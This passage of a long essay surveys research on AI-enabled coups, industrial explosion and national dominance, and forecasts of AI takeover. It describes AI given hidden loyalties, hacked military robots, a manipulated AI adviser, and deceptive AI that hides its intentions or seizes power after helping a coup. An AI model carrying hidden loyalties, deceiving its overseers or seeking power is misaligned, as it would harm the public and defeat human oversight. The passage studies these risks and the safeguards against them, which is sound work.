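| Hidden loyalty | The army's robots obey someone outside the chain of command | Autonomous weapons developed with compromised AI |
| Hacking | Attackers disable some of the army's robots and take control of others | Many autonomous weapons, and attackers with far better AI than the defenders |
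| Secret build-up | A group makes its own weapons and overpowers the army | AI and robots that can design and build weapons without human workers |
| Conventional coup | Officers seize power, or an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power | AI that replaces officials or gives one side much better strategy and propaganda |

Only the first three of these routes require the army to have automated a large part of its forces. In the report's example of a conventional military coup, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it so that it tells them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters can then create the expectation of victory that Singh thinks decides coups without having to seize a radio station.

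Davidson and his co-authors named heads of state, leaders of AI projects and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. A company would already have exclusive access to its own AI, whereas a president would first have to get control of it. But the company would have to keep its plan secret, possibly for years, while auditors and rivals developed better tests. A president could act openly and claim to be acting lawfully. Davidson also told Filan that a future military would probably consist of hundreds of different AI systems and kinds of equipment, and that making them all answer to one company might be too hard even for very capable AI. Davidson saw considerations on both sides, but the technical obstacles seem to make a president more likely than a company to attempt a coup.

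As far as Davidson knew, no arms manufacturer had ever used its own weapons to overthrow a modern government. He thought this was because manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons and because armies buy from several competing firms. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would leave the army without competing suppliers.

He expected people to move towards such a coup gradually, and didn't think anyone was already planning one. They would want to lead the most important project, then want to protect it from interference, and would find good reasons for each step. He was also very worried about China and Russia, where the leader already has so much control that a loyal AI workforce would mainly complete it.

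### From one country to the world

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the best way to rule the world might be to take over the United States first, because it was already very powerful and led in AI. The new ruler could then use that lead to develop weapons that other countries couldn't resist, as Shulman and Aschenbrenner had described, or could let the American economy outgrow everyone else's.

A coup would make such a campaign more likely by removing people who might refuse to take part. An elected government has to persuade voters, legislators and soldiers to support a war of conquest, but a ruler with an obedient army doesn't. But a coup wouldn't remove obstacles abroad, such as nuclear deterrence and sabotage, and other countries might act while the new ruler was still taking control at home.

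The leading country might also expand without fighting. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the Docker interview, it could bring about coups elsewhere by supplying AI that has hidden loyalties, or by giving a politician it favoured exclusive access to advanced AI. Foreign governments could protect themselves by refusing to buy AI they couldn't inspect, but without equally good AI of their own, they would give up some economic and military strength.

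The case for this second stage is less developed. Davidson offered only brief thoughts on it and said that most of his research was about how someone would seize power in the first place.

### The 10% estimate

Docker asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the next thirty years. Davidson guessed "10% or something" for the United States. He put the risk from existing political trends, without AI, at around 2%, so he thought AI made a coup about five times as likely.

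His main reason was that he expected AI to keep improving quickly, and perhaps faster once it could do AI research. He also thought that the two groups most able to attempt a coup faced too few constraints. Congress showed little interest in regulating AI companies, and the president was using sophisticated legal strategies to increase presidential power, often successfully. He expected most of the warning signs, such as the gap between the best AI and what the public can use, to get worse by default.

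Davidson didn't expect the 10% risk to be spread evenly over thirty years, which would be about a third of a percentage point a year. He expected the danger to arise and be settled within about four years, perhaps with no election during that time. If the AI running the government and the army by then was loyal to the law, the danger might almost disappear.

When Docker asked about the next five years, Davidson gave no probability but wouldn't rule out a coup. He said AI research might be automated in three years, a few people might control superintelligent AI in the fourth, and one of them might seize power in the fifth.

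Davidson's 10% is a guess about one country, and he didn't show how he arrived at it. It doesn't include coups in China or Russia, or the chance that a coup leads to world takeover. The 2% is also hard to determine, because people can disagree for years about whether a coup has taken place when an elected leader removes checks and balances one at a time, as in Venezuela or Hungary.

### Human takeover and AI takeover compared

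The two kinds of takeover could look almost the same from the outside. In both, AI gets into the army's systems under false pretences and uses them to seize power. They differ in whether the AI seeks power because its training went wrong or because a person told it to.

Like MacAskill, Davidson thought a human plotter would have an easier time in some ways, since people can set up companies, buy military equipment and run for president. But he thought AI systems would find it easier to conspire across companies. If one company's AI turns out to have dangerous goals of its own, AIs at other companies that use similar methods may well have the same problem, and they could cooperate. There is less reason to expect this with hidden loyalties, because one chief executive giving an AI a hidden loyalty is little evidence that others have done so.

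He told AXRP that AI-enabled coups were perhaps the second most important danger from AI, after AI takeover and ahead of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He reasoned that few people want to kill everyone, but many want more power, and some of them already control advanced AI. Because so few people were working to prevent coups, he thought extra effort on them would do more good than extra effort on preventing AI takeover.

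Davidson explained more directly than MacAskill why he had turned to studying human takeover. He said that researchers had neglected the subject because they thought AI would be very hard to align, which made AI takeover seem much more likely. He thought alignment would most likely prove easy, with small problems along the way, and said this had made him relatively more interested in human power grabs.

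Davidson also attributed the neglect to researchers' assumption that AI takeover would be far worse. They reasoned that an AI with alien values might kill everyone and create nothing worthwhile afterwards, while even a very selfish dictator could use only so much and might do something good with the rest of the universe. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in early 2025 that human takeover could be worse, but didn't explain why. In the Docker interview, he said that one ruler would be worse than ten, partly because ten people hold more moral views and have to compromise, and partly because a contest with a single winner selects more strongly for psychopaths. If so, a dictator may be much less generous than the older argument assumed.

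The answer affects what people should try to prevent. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, while a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it and rule out any later AI takeover. Stopping the person seizing power would then do more harm than good if it left more than a 10% chance of an AI takeover. But a human takeover might not rule out an AI takeover, because the person seizing power has to trust AI with the army.

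### Whether existing checks would hold

Wiblin pointed out that a robot army loyal to one person is an obvious danger. Congress has a large say in what the military buys, and it doesn't want to lose power to a president or a general. Davidson agreed that people would raise the alarm and take precautions, but he thought they would have to guard against badly designed chains of command, hidden loyalties and hacking at once. Someone who warned of hidden loyalties might have no evidence, while the threat from a foreign rival would seem real and urgent.

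The objection is stronger against a gradual coup by an elected leader. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and senators serve six-year terms. Davidson said he found it hard to see how a leader could get absolute power quickly this way, even with superhuman campaign advice. He thought the leader might instead push through careless automation of the army and finish with a military coup. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether Congress insists on strict rules for the first autonomous weapons while there are still human soldiers who can refuse an illegal order.

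### Whether rival AI projects would keep one another in check

If several companies had equally good AI, nobody would have exclusive access to the best. It would also be harder to hide an AI's loyalties. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people could use one of two independently developed AIs to audit the other, since there would be no particular reason to think someone had tampered with both.

But competition does little to stop a president from demanding a loyal army. Davidson told Docker that even a hundred AI companies wouldn't matter, because the government would still choose which AI to put in its robots and whom that AI obeyed. Filan suggested that opponents might resist with their own AI. Davidson replied that they couldn't install it on robots the government controlled, and that an AI outside the government could give advice but had no legal authority to act.

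Competition between companies therefore protects well against a coup by a company but poorly against one by a head of state. That competition may also be temporary, since Davidson expected that the first company to automate its research would quickly pull ahead.

### Whether the AI would hand over power

A person who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI to give the power back. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledged that a coup carried out with deceptive AI "might well temporarily succeed" before the AI took power for itself. They thought obviously untrustworthy AI would deter plotters.

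Filan hoped the same fear would deter company leaders. A chief executive who created an AI with a hidden loyalty would have learned that AI can hide its goals, and should wonder whether this AI was hiding other goals too. Filan thought even a one-in-twenty chance of this should worry someone who already had a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company might have good tests for deception that the AI had never learned to pass, and would probably have accepted some risk already by releasing its AI to the public. But he granted that a plotter would want to get the AI into the army sooner than a cautious company would, so a leader who took the danger seriously might hold back.

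Filan's argument is most reassuring about leaders who take the danger seriously, but they are less likely to attempt a coup anyway. An overconfident leader could go ahead and then lose control of the AI. Filan also noted that successful alignment research wouldn't prevent a coup by a president, since such a coup needs an AI that reliably does what a person wants. Davidson thought alignment research would make a coup more likely only if it became widely known that the problem was solved, because a president who wrongly believed it was solved would attempt the coup too.

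An AI with its own goals might also encourage a leader to seize power and then push the leader aside. Davidson found this plausible, but thought that powerful people rarely need encouragement. He argued that people who fear this kind of AI takeover should support safeguards against coups, because an AI can't use a would-be dictator who has no chance of success.

### Safeguards and their adoption

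Forethought's report proposes rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to keep power spread among many people. It recommends that AI follow the law and refuse to help anyone create hidden loyalties. No single person should command enough military robots to stage a coup, so orders to large groups of robots should pass through several human officers or need several people's approval. Armies should buy AI from more than one developer, and autonomous weapons should have an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment.

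To enforce these rules, AI companies would have independent auditors check their models for hidden loyalties and would protect their systems against tampering, even by their most senior executives. Davidson also wanted companies to stop giving their staff unrestricted access to AI. An employee with a good reason to do one kind of dangerous work could get permission for that work alone.

The proposals for spreading power include giving the public access to AI that is good at strategy, or at least giving access to legislators from all major parties, auditors and many of the company's employees. Weapons design is too dangerous to share widely, so several branches of government would oversee it. Davidson and his co-authors also advised against merging a country's AI projects unless this was necessary to reduce other risks. Spreading power can conflict with reducing those risks, because a single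 project could be easier to protect from theft and would have less reason to rush. Aschenbrenner and others who feared theft by China had good reasons to prefer tighter control.

It is also hard to decide who should interpret the rules. If AI obeyed a committee's reading of the law without question, the committee could stage a coup. If it relied on its own reading, someone might find a loophole. The report's most confident advice was to test AI on a huge number of unusual cases before giving it power, which would reduce the problem but not solve it.

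A president or chief executive could try to remove the safeguards before attempting a coup. Davidson answered that most people who seize power don't plan it years ahead but take an opportunity when it appears, so safeguards that cause little trouble in daily work may survive long enough to keep the opportunity from arising. This hope is reasonable for an ambitious executive who drifts towards power, but much less so for a head of state already trying to weaken the courts. Davidson thought that AI loyal to the law, which reported suspicious orders, could eventually make coups harder than they had been with human soldiers and officials, provided that governments adopted it before anyone had an army loyal to them.

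Few of these safeguards existed in April 2025. AI companies trained their models to refuse harmful requests and monitored how people used them, but Davidson and his colleagues thought these protections were too easy to get around, and the companies hadn't designed their rules with coups in mind. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson said that, as he understood it, staff at leading companies could get unrestricted models fairly easily, though some companies planned to change this. In July 2025 he told Docker that no leading company had put in place the full protection against tampering that he recommended. He also saw an "absolute lack of interest in regulating AI companies" in the United States, which left companies free to decide whether to adopt the safeguards.

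## May to August 2025: the industrial explosion and whether one country could outgrow the world

Davidson had suggested that a ruler who took over the United States might not have to conquer anyone else, because the American economy could outgrow all the others. In May, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimated how fast an economy run by machines could grow in *The Industrial Explosion*. In August, Davidson considered whether growth like that would let one country leave the rest behind in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

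An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production that occurs once automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. The first of the two pieces about it is a rough research note that its authors shared for feedback, and Davidson wrote that he held the conclusions of the second lightly.

### From better-managed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar expected the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. Office work leaves plenty of records for an AI to learn from, while data about physical work is expensive to collect. Robot technology also improves more slowly, doubling in efficiency every one to four years by their estimate, compared with a year or less for AI software. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would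 need years to make a million more.

They therefore thought the growth would begin with AI managing human workers. People might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them work and advise them from moment to moment. It could also reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that this would raise physical output about tenfold, once, by multiplying three gains:

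| Source of the gain | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker performs like the best | About 2-fold | Within a firm, workers three standard deviations above average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Each firm performs like the best | About 3-fold | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| Office workers move to manual work | About 2-fold | A guess |

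The product is 12, which they rounded down to 10. But multiplying the gains counts some of them twice if the best firms do well partly because they hire the best workers. Only about one worker in 700 is three standard deviations above average. Doubling the number of manual workers also won't double output unless the new workers have tools, vehicles and materials. A tenfold gain looks high if AI only copies the best current practice, though it might also find improvements that no firm has made yet.

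Human bodies limit how far this can go, so in the next stage robots replace the workers. Factories of different machines would make parts for other machines and together reproduce the whole collection, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the robots would be humanoid at first, because most existing equipment fits human operators.

### How long the first doubling would take

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in two ways that it could double in about a year with today's physical technology and abundant AI to run it.

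One was to compare what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they needed about two years to produce as much value as their capital was worth. (*The Industrial Explosion* mistakenly gives both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) Davidson and Hadshar thought superhuman management might cut this time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year. Their calculation treats all manufacturing as interchangeable, although a bakery can't switch to making machine tools. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that would have to grow along with the factories.

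The other method was to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in about five months. But the current price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of its factory, because the owner can spread that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double every year, their output would have to cover the cost of new factories ten times as quickly. Factories also take a year or two to build. For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar raised their estimate to between one and two years. They then lowered it to about a year because AI would replace the human staff who design and manage production.

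They rightly put less weight on this second calculation, because it values the robots' work at today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs. They also gave two slightly different estimates of how long the first doubling would take, about a year in the main text of their note and "a few years" at the end of one appendix. The longer estimate is closer to what happened with solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

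Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, later made a more careful estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other and therefore include the mines and power stations. He also concluded that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a Forethought podcast interview with Moorhouse, he argued that this held even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

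Binder was one of two people who had suggested the factory calculation to Davidson and Hadshar, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. The tables can show how fast machines could reproduce if labour were free, but not whether AI will be able to do all the work or whether people will let it.

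### From a year to a week

Growth speeds up if robots get cheaper to make. When the cost of a robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. To estimate how soon this would happen, Davidson and Hadshar used experience curves, which relate an industry's costs to how much it has produced. Their only figure for robots came from an investment firm that supplied no raw data, so they used curves from other industries. Costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for computer hardware and similar goods, 1 to 10 doublings in the chemical industry, and about 3 in the economy as a whole. From this they guessed that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

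That is a wide range. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the doubling time halves after every fixed number of doublings. After five halvings, a doubling takes about 11 days.

| Doublings before each step | Time until a doubling takes 11 days | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 years | 32-fold |
| 3 | About 6 years | About 33,000-fold |
| 5 | About 10 years | About 34 million-fold |

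In the slowest of these cases, other countries would have most of a decade to copy the leader or act against it.

Full-sized machines would eventually reach a limit too. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar expected a final stage of nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble almost any structure the laws of physics allow. They used living things to estimate how fast this stage could grow. Some bacteria double in hours, but bacteria may be too simple to rebuild a modern economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar concluded that physical production might eventually double in days or weeks.

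Animals are useful evidence that complicated things can reproduce quickly. But a rat grows from food that other organisms have made, and its reproduction doesn't require manufacturing computer chips.

Davidson and Hadshar also checked whether the robots would use up Earth's energy before they got that fast. They calculated that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 robots that each used as much energy as a human body, a billion times the number of humanoid robots that companies had built. If experience curves held over the whole increase, the doubling time would fall to a few days on a cautious assumption and a few hours on a middling one. On the most aggressive assumption it would fall to less than a second, which shows how unreliable the method becomes when extended that far.

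Starting from the small number of existing humanoid robots exaggerates how much there is left to learn, because people have long been building factories and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar wrote elsewhere in their note that world energy use could grow 1,000 to 10,000-fold. If the middling assumption applies to that increase, the doubling time falls to between two and five weeks, which is still within their range but far longer than hours.

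### How accelerating growth widens a lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse had already pointed out that a leading country can extend its lead when growth accelerates. Countries' economies have recently doubled at a fairly steady pace, about every thirty years. Davidson argued in Forethought's essay that AGI could make growth accelerate, because a country could spend its output on making more workers, in the form of AI and robots, who would produce more output to spend on still more workers. He illustrated the result with the formula

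Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula, a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they develop like this:

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
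|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

The follower's output grows the whole time and nearly doubles. It falls behind only because the leader grows much faster. At t = 50 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so the formula can't describe a real economy for long. Davidson used it for the period before growth runs into physical limits. He thought output would have to double every couple of years before one country could become nearly the whole world economy.

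The result depends entirely on larger economies growing faster. If size slowed growth even slightly, the follower would gradually catch up. Large countries don't generally grow faster than small ones today, so the argument depends on robots and AI changing how growth works.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson then raised four objections to his own argument. The first is that countries trade, so the unit that grows is a trading bloc rather than a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at once and the others traded freely with one another, their bloc would start three times as large as America and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

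Davidson thought the United States might outgrow the world through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. A similar rise, with American output growing eightfold relative to everyone else's, would take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 73%. It would take China from a fifth to two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and left the rest of the world with 92% of output, so it is weak evidence that a country can go from a quarter to nearly three-quarters. Davidson's other candidate, a bloc of the United States and its allies, is more convincing because they already produce more than half of world output and would not need such a rise.

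The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on companies in many countries, including ASML, a Dutch firm whose machines print the finest circuits. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows.

Davidson answered that a leading country might accept the loss. Suppose a break in trade cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about nineteen months. It might not have to stop trading, since threatening to stop could win it better terms. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

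This works if the break hurts both sides equally, but it might not. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output, and its production falls to a third of its earlier level while production elsewhere falls only to half. Both sides then produce the same amount, and the leader has lost its majority.

### Technological diffusion

Davidson found his third objection, technological diffusion, fairly convincing. Followers can copy what a leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train their AI on the output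 of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

Hanson had made a similar argument against Yudkowsky in 2008, that sharing across the AI industry would keep any one project from getting far ahead. Davidson applied it to countries and added a reason their companies would share. AGI would give the United States an abundance of intellectual work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are elsewhere. An American AI company could therefore make a lot of money by telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would build the next generation, also in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the profit.

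Such a sale makes both companies richer, and neither has a reason to care that it also helps Germany catch up. For the United States to outgrow the world, its government would have to forbid many profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer for some time. Davidson thought many Americans would also object to shutting out other democracies.

He could imagine two kinds of actors making the effort anyway. One was a small group that had seized power in a coup and could use obedient AI to control the whole economy. The other was an alliance of the United States and friendly countries that wanted to outgrow authoritarian ones. It could extend the existing export controls on AI chips. A bloc led by China might do the same if China led in AI.

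Some governments can impose strict control more easily than others. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether they might lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance. In that case, the dominant country would not be the one with the best AI, contrary to most earlier forecasts.

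### Later splits, and space

The last objection is that the winners could then do the same to each other. If a hundred people each controlled 1% of the economy, fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine. But then twenty-six of the fifty-one could outgrow the remaining twenty-five, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gave reasons why they might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He found two other reasons more compelling. A bloc of democracies might hold together because its members share an ideology, and a single country has a government that can stop half its economy from breaking away. One reader questioned the last reason, arguing that a government can restrain the rich partly because the population backs it, and that the population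 might lose its power once machines did the work. If so, the winning group could keep shrinking, which would bring Davidson's argument back to the small groups in his work on coups.

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet, especially the Sun's energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse had argued that a leader could use space to make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson treated whether space could create dominance as a separate question. If a country with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of the solar system, its share wouldn't change. Space would make it dominant only if an early start let it take nearly everything, which he thought plausible but didn't try to settle.

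He concluded that a leading country, or more likely a bloc, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He didn't know whether anyone would make that effort, and he was "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep the United States or a bloc it led below 90% of world output.

### What economic dominance would be worth

Davidson had presented economic growth as a peaceful route to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that wealth doesn't give a country power over rivals with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country.

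Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. He replied that a country that controlled nearly everything beyond Earth would decide humanity's long-term future even if it never conquered Russia, though he admitted that this changes what "dominance" means. He also argued that enormous wealth would probably bring technology able to defeat a nuclear deterrent at some point. That argument relies on military power again, so a purely peaceful route would leave nuclear states independent on Earth.

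In the January 2026 podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discussed how having twice a rival's output could mean a technological lead of thirty years. A larger economy gives a country such a lead only if it is larger because its technology is better. If size alone gave a lead of thirty years per doubling, the United States, with an economy 15 times as large as Russia's, would have weapons more than a century ahead of Russia's, and it plainly doesn't.

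### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson considered whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, by lobbying for favourable rules, or by sabotaging its rivals. It would then have nearly all the world's intellectual labour but very few of its factories.

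Davidson estimated the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times its annual output. No company could buy half of that, so a company would have to build its own. He assumed, generously, that the company acquired $1 trillion of capital and then had nine months before a rival developed equally good AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than everyone else combined.

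The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The company would end up with about $23 trillion if the doubling time were two months, but only $1.7 trillion if it were one year, the pace Davidson expected soon after AGI. He concluded that a company outgrowing the world was plausible but unlikely, and noted that the government would have strong security reasons to intervene. But a company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals.

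Davidson later revised this after a reader asked why he had used the growth rate just after AGI, when the company's AI would keep improving for months. He agreed that the relevant rate was the one after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, and wrote in a note added to Forethought's essay that the company's success was more plausible than he had thought. But he also decided that $1 trillion of capital and a nine-month lead were too generous. His new example had a company with about $250 billion of capital, a six-month lead and robots that initially doubled in number every month.

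Six monthly doublings would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion. To reach $400 trillion in six months, the capital would have to double about every 17 days on average. Davidson expected growth to accelerate. He also pointed out that the target is easier to reach because the rest of the world wouldn't use all its capital for growth, but he would still have bet against the company.

### Whether a six-month lead would be enough

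Kokotajlo thought Davidson expected far too much diffusion. In comments on the essay, he returned to a point from his 2019 post on slow takeoff, that people leak and copy secrets at human speed. If AI made a country's economy advance a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart its products and learn to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Spies would also learn less once AI did the research and few humans knew anything worth stealing.

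Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, because AI would do both. After a few exchanges, he and Kokotajlo realised they had been imagining different situations. Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader had superintelligence. Davidson was assuming that China's AI was six months behind America's and that European companies could use both.

They then discussed how much a six-month lead would matter. Davidson estimated that during a rapid intelligence explosion, such a lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much smarter. He accepted that Germany might be unable to keep up if it had to rely on Chinese AI. But he expected AI software to improve more slowly after a while, so Germany would eventually get AI about as good as America's. Germany might then catch up if the industrial explosion still had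 years to run. Kokotajlo expected the intelligence and industrial explosions to overlap, leaving the leader with more than half of the useful economy before anyone else had comparable AI.

He went further than Davidson and argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But when he tried to describe how Israel might do it with 5% of the world's computing power, he conceded that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would catch up quickly. He asked Davidson to imagine that Israel kept its lead anyway.

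Davidson also doubted that existing companies would cooperate. ASML could refuse to share its knowledge cheaply, wait six months and make a deal with the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo thought superintelligent AI could get around this by hacking ASML, buying it, bribing its employees or paying its suppliers to work for someone else. Davidson answered that ASML keeps its secrets on computers with no internet connection and in people's heads, and that even a very capable newcomer would need months to replace what ASML had built up over years.

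Much of the disagreement is about how fast robots could multiply. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of the world's physical capital and nobody else's grows for six months. If its capital doubles once a year, its share rises only to about 32%. If its capital doubles every three months, its share reaches 57%, more than the rest of the world combined. Israel produces about half a percent of world output. If it also held half a percent of the world's capital, its capital would have to double about every three and a half weeks to reach half the world's total in six months.

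The doubling time of about a year that Davidson and Hadshar estimated is therefore much too long for Kokotajlo's argument, which depends on AI inventing better ways of manufacturing almost immediately. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could develop and build nanotechnology within three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage its rivals and so keep its lead for years instead of months.

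### Economists' doubts and the White House paper

Davidson acknowledged that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. The economist Matt Clancy explained some of the reasons in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth. He granted that growth had accelerated before and had sometimes reached double digits, so it could happen again. But the fastest-growing Asian economies had been catching up with richer countries, and people don't usually credit their success to a sudden increase in the supply of intelligence. The world had also adopted several transformative technologies since the first Industrial Revolution without explosive growth. This is a good reason to doubt that AI which only helps people will bring explosive growth, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI and robots could do so by replacing workers entirely, because no earlier technology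 did that.

In January 2026 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The title refers to the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the Council considered whether AI might cause national economies to diverge again. It focused mostly on "narrow" AI, which can do some human tasks but not all of them, and largely left out AGI.

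The Council collected estimates of how much AI would raise output:

| Estimate | Effect of AI | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Output 0.9% to 1.6% higher after ten years | United States |
| Goldman Sachs | Output 7% higher after ten years | World |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Output 20% to 45% higher after ten years | United States |
| Hanson | Output grows by at least 45% every year | World |

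Only Hanson, in a 2001 paper, assumed that machines could do everything people do. His estimate of 45% growth a year would double an economy in less than two years, about the speed Davidson thought one country would need to outgrow the world. The other estimates are for a single rise in output over a decade or so. Even if the United States gained the full 45% estimated by Aldasoro and colleagues and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise only from about 25% to about 33%. The economists and Davidson therefore disagree less about full automation than their numbers make it seem, because most of the economists were not estimating its effects.

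The Council of Economic Advisers argued that the lowest estimates already looked too low, because investment in AI had added to American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But that figure measures spending on AI, not what AI helped people produce, so it doesn't refute economists who expect poor returns on the investment.

The Council also had a different divide in mind from Davidson's. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) described the paper as mainly about the divide between rich countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind. The Council also compared rich countries with one another. Between 2013 and 2024, private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States and about $50 billion in the whole European Union. Such a gap could make Europe relatively poorer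 without giving America close to half of the world economy.

The paper describes an American-led partnership on AI supply chains called Pax Silica, which resembles Davidson's trading bloc and whose members include Japan and Qatar. But the administration also aimed at "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports could make other countries depend on American suppliers. They would also spread the technology that Davidson argues a country would have to keep to itself to outgrow the rest of the world.

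## Forecasts that AI itself takes over: AI 2027, Yudkowsky and Soares

A group that stages a coup with AI, or a country that uses AI to outgrow the rest of the world, needs AI that does what its owner wants. Yudkowsky has kept arguing since 2020 that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do that, so whoever builds one will lose control of it and everyone will die. Kokotajlo also thinks AI takeover is the most likely outcome, but he now takes rule by a small group of humans more seriously than he did in 2019. *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with four co-authors in April 2025, has one ending in which AI takes over and another in which a small group of humans rules.

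### Why it would not matter who built it

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions in an online chat with invited researchers, most of them anonymous. He expected DeepMind to build AGI first and another group to follow about a year later, or sooner if a government stole the code immediately. Within two years, he thought, AGI would start to spread to Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal from one another. He thought the first few builders might have the sense not to run their systems at full power, but anyone with more chips could make such a system more capable, and he expected someone eventually to do so.

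He also told the group that an AI might not have to rewrite its own code to gain ability quickly. Simple designs had improved surprisingly fast with more computing power, so AI might reach human level or somewhat beyond and stay there for a while before the sudden leap he had forecast in 2008. He took this as a defeat for Hanson, but it is also a problem for his own earlier forecast. If chips matter more than secret insights, the lead goes to whoever can buy the most chips, as Shulman had argued, and a small project with a brilliant idea has less chance of beating everyone.

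In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Most of the list explains why he expected alignment to fail. He argued that developers can't choose what an AI wants by rewarding the behaviour they see. His main example was evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes, but people used contraception once they were intelligent enough to invent it. He thought an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour would, because experience keeps correcting an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong goals.

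Developers also have to train the AI while it is too weak to kill anyone, then rely on that training once it is strong enough to do so. One problem they need to catch is an AI that hides its intentions. Yudkowsky guessed that this would appear about halfway through the full list of problems, in which case the remaining half would first appear in an AI that already knew how to hide them.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out one world-saving task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

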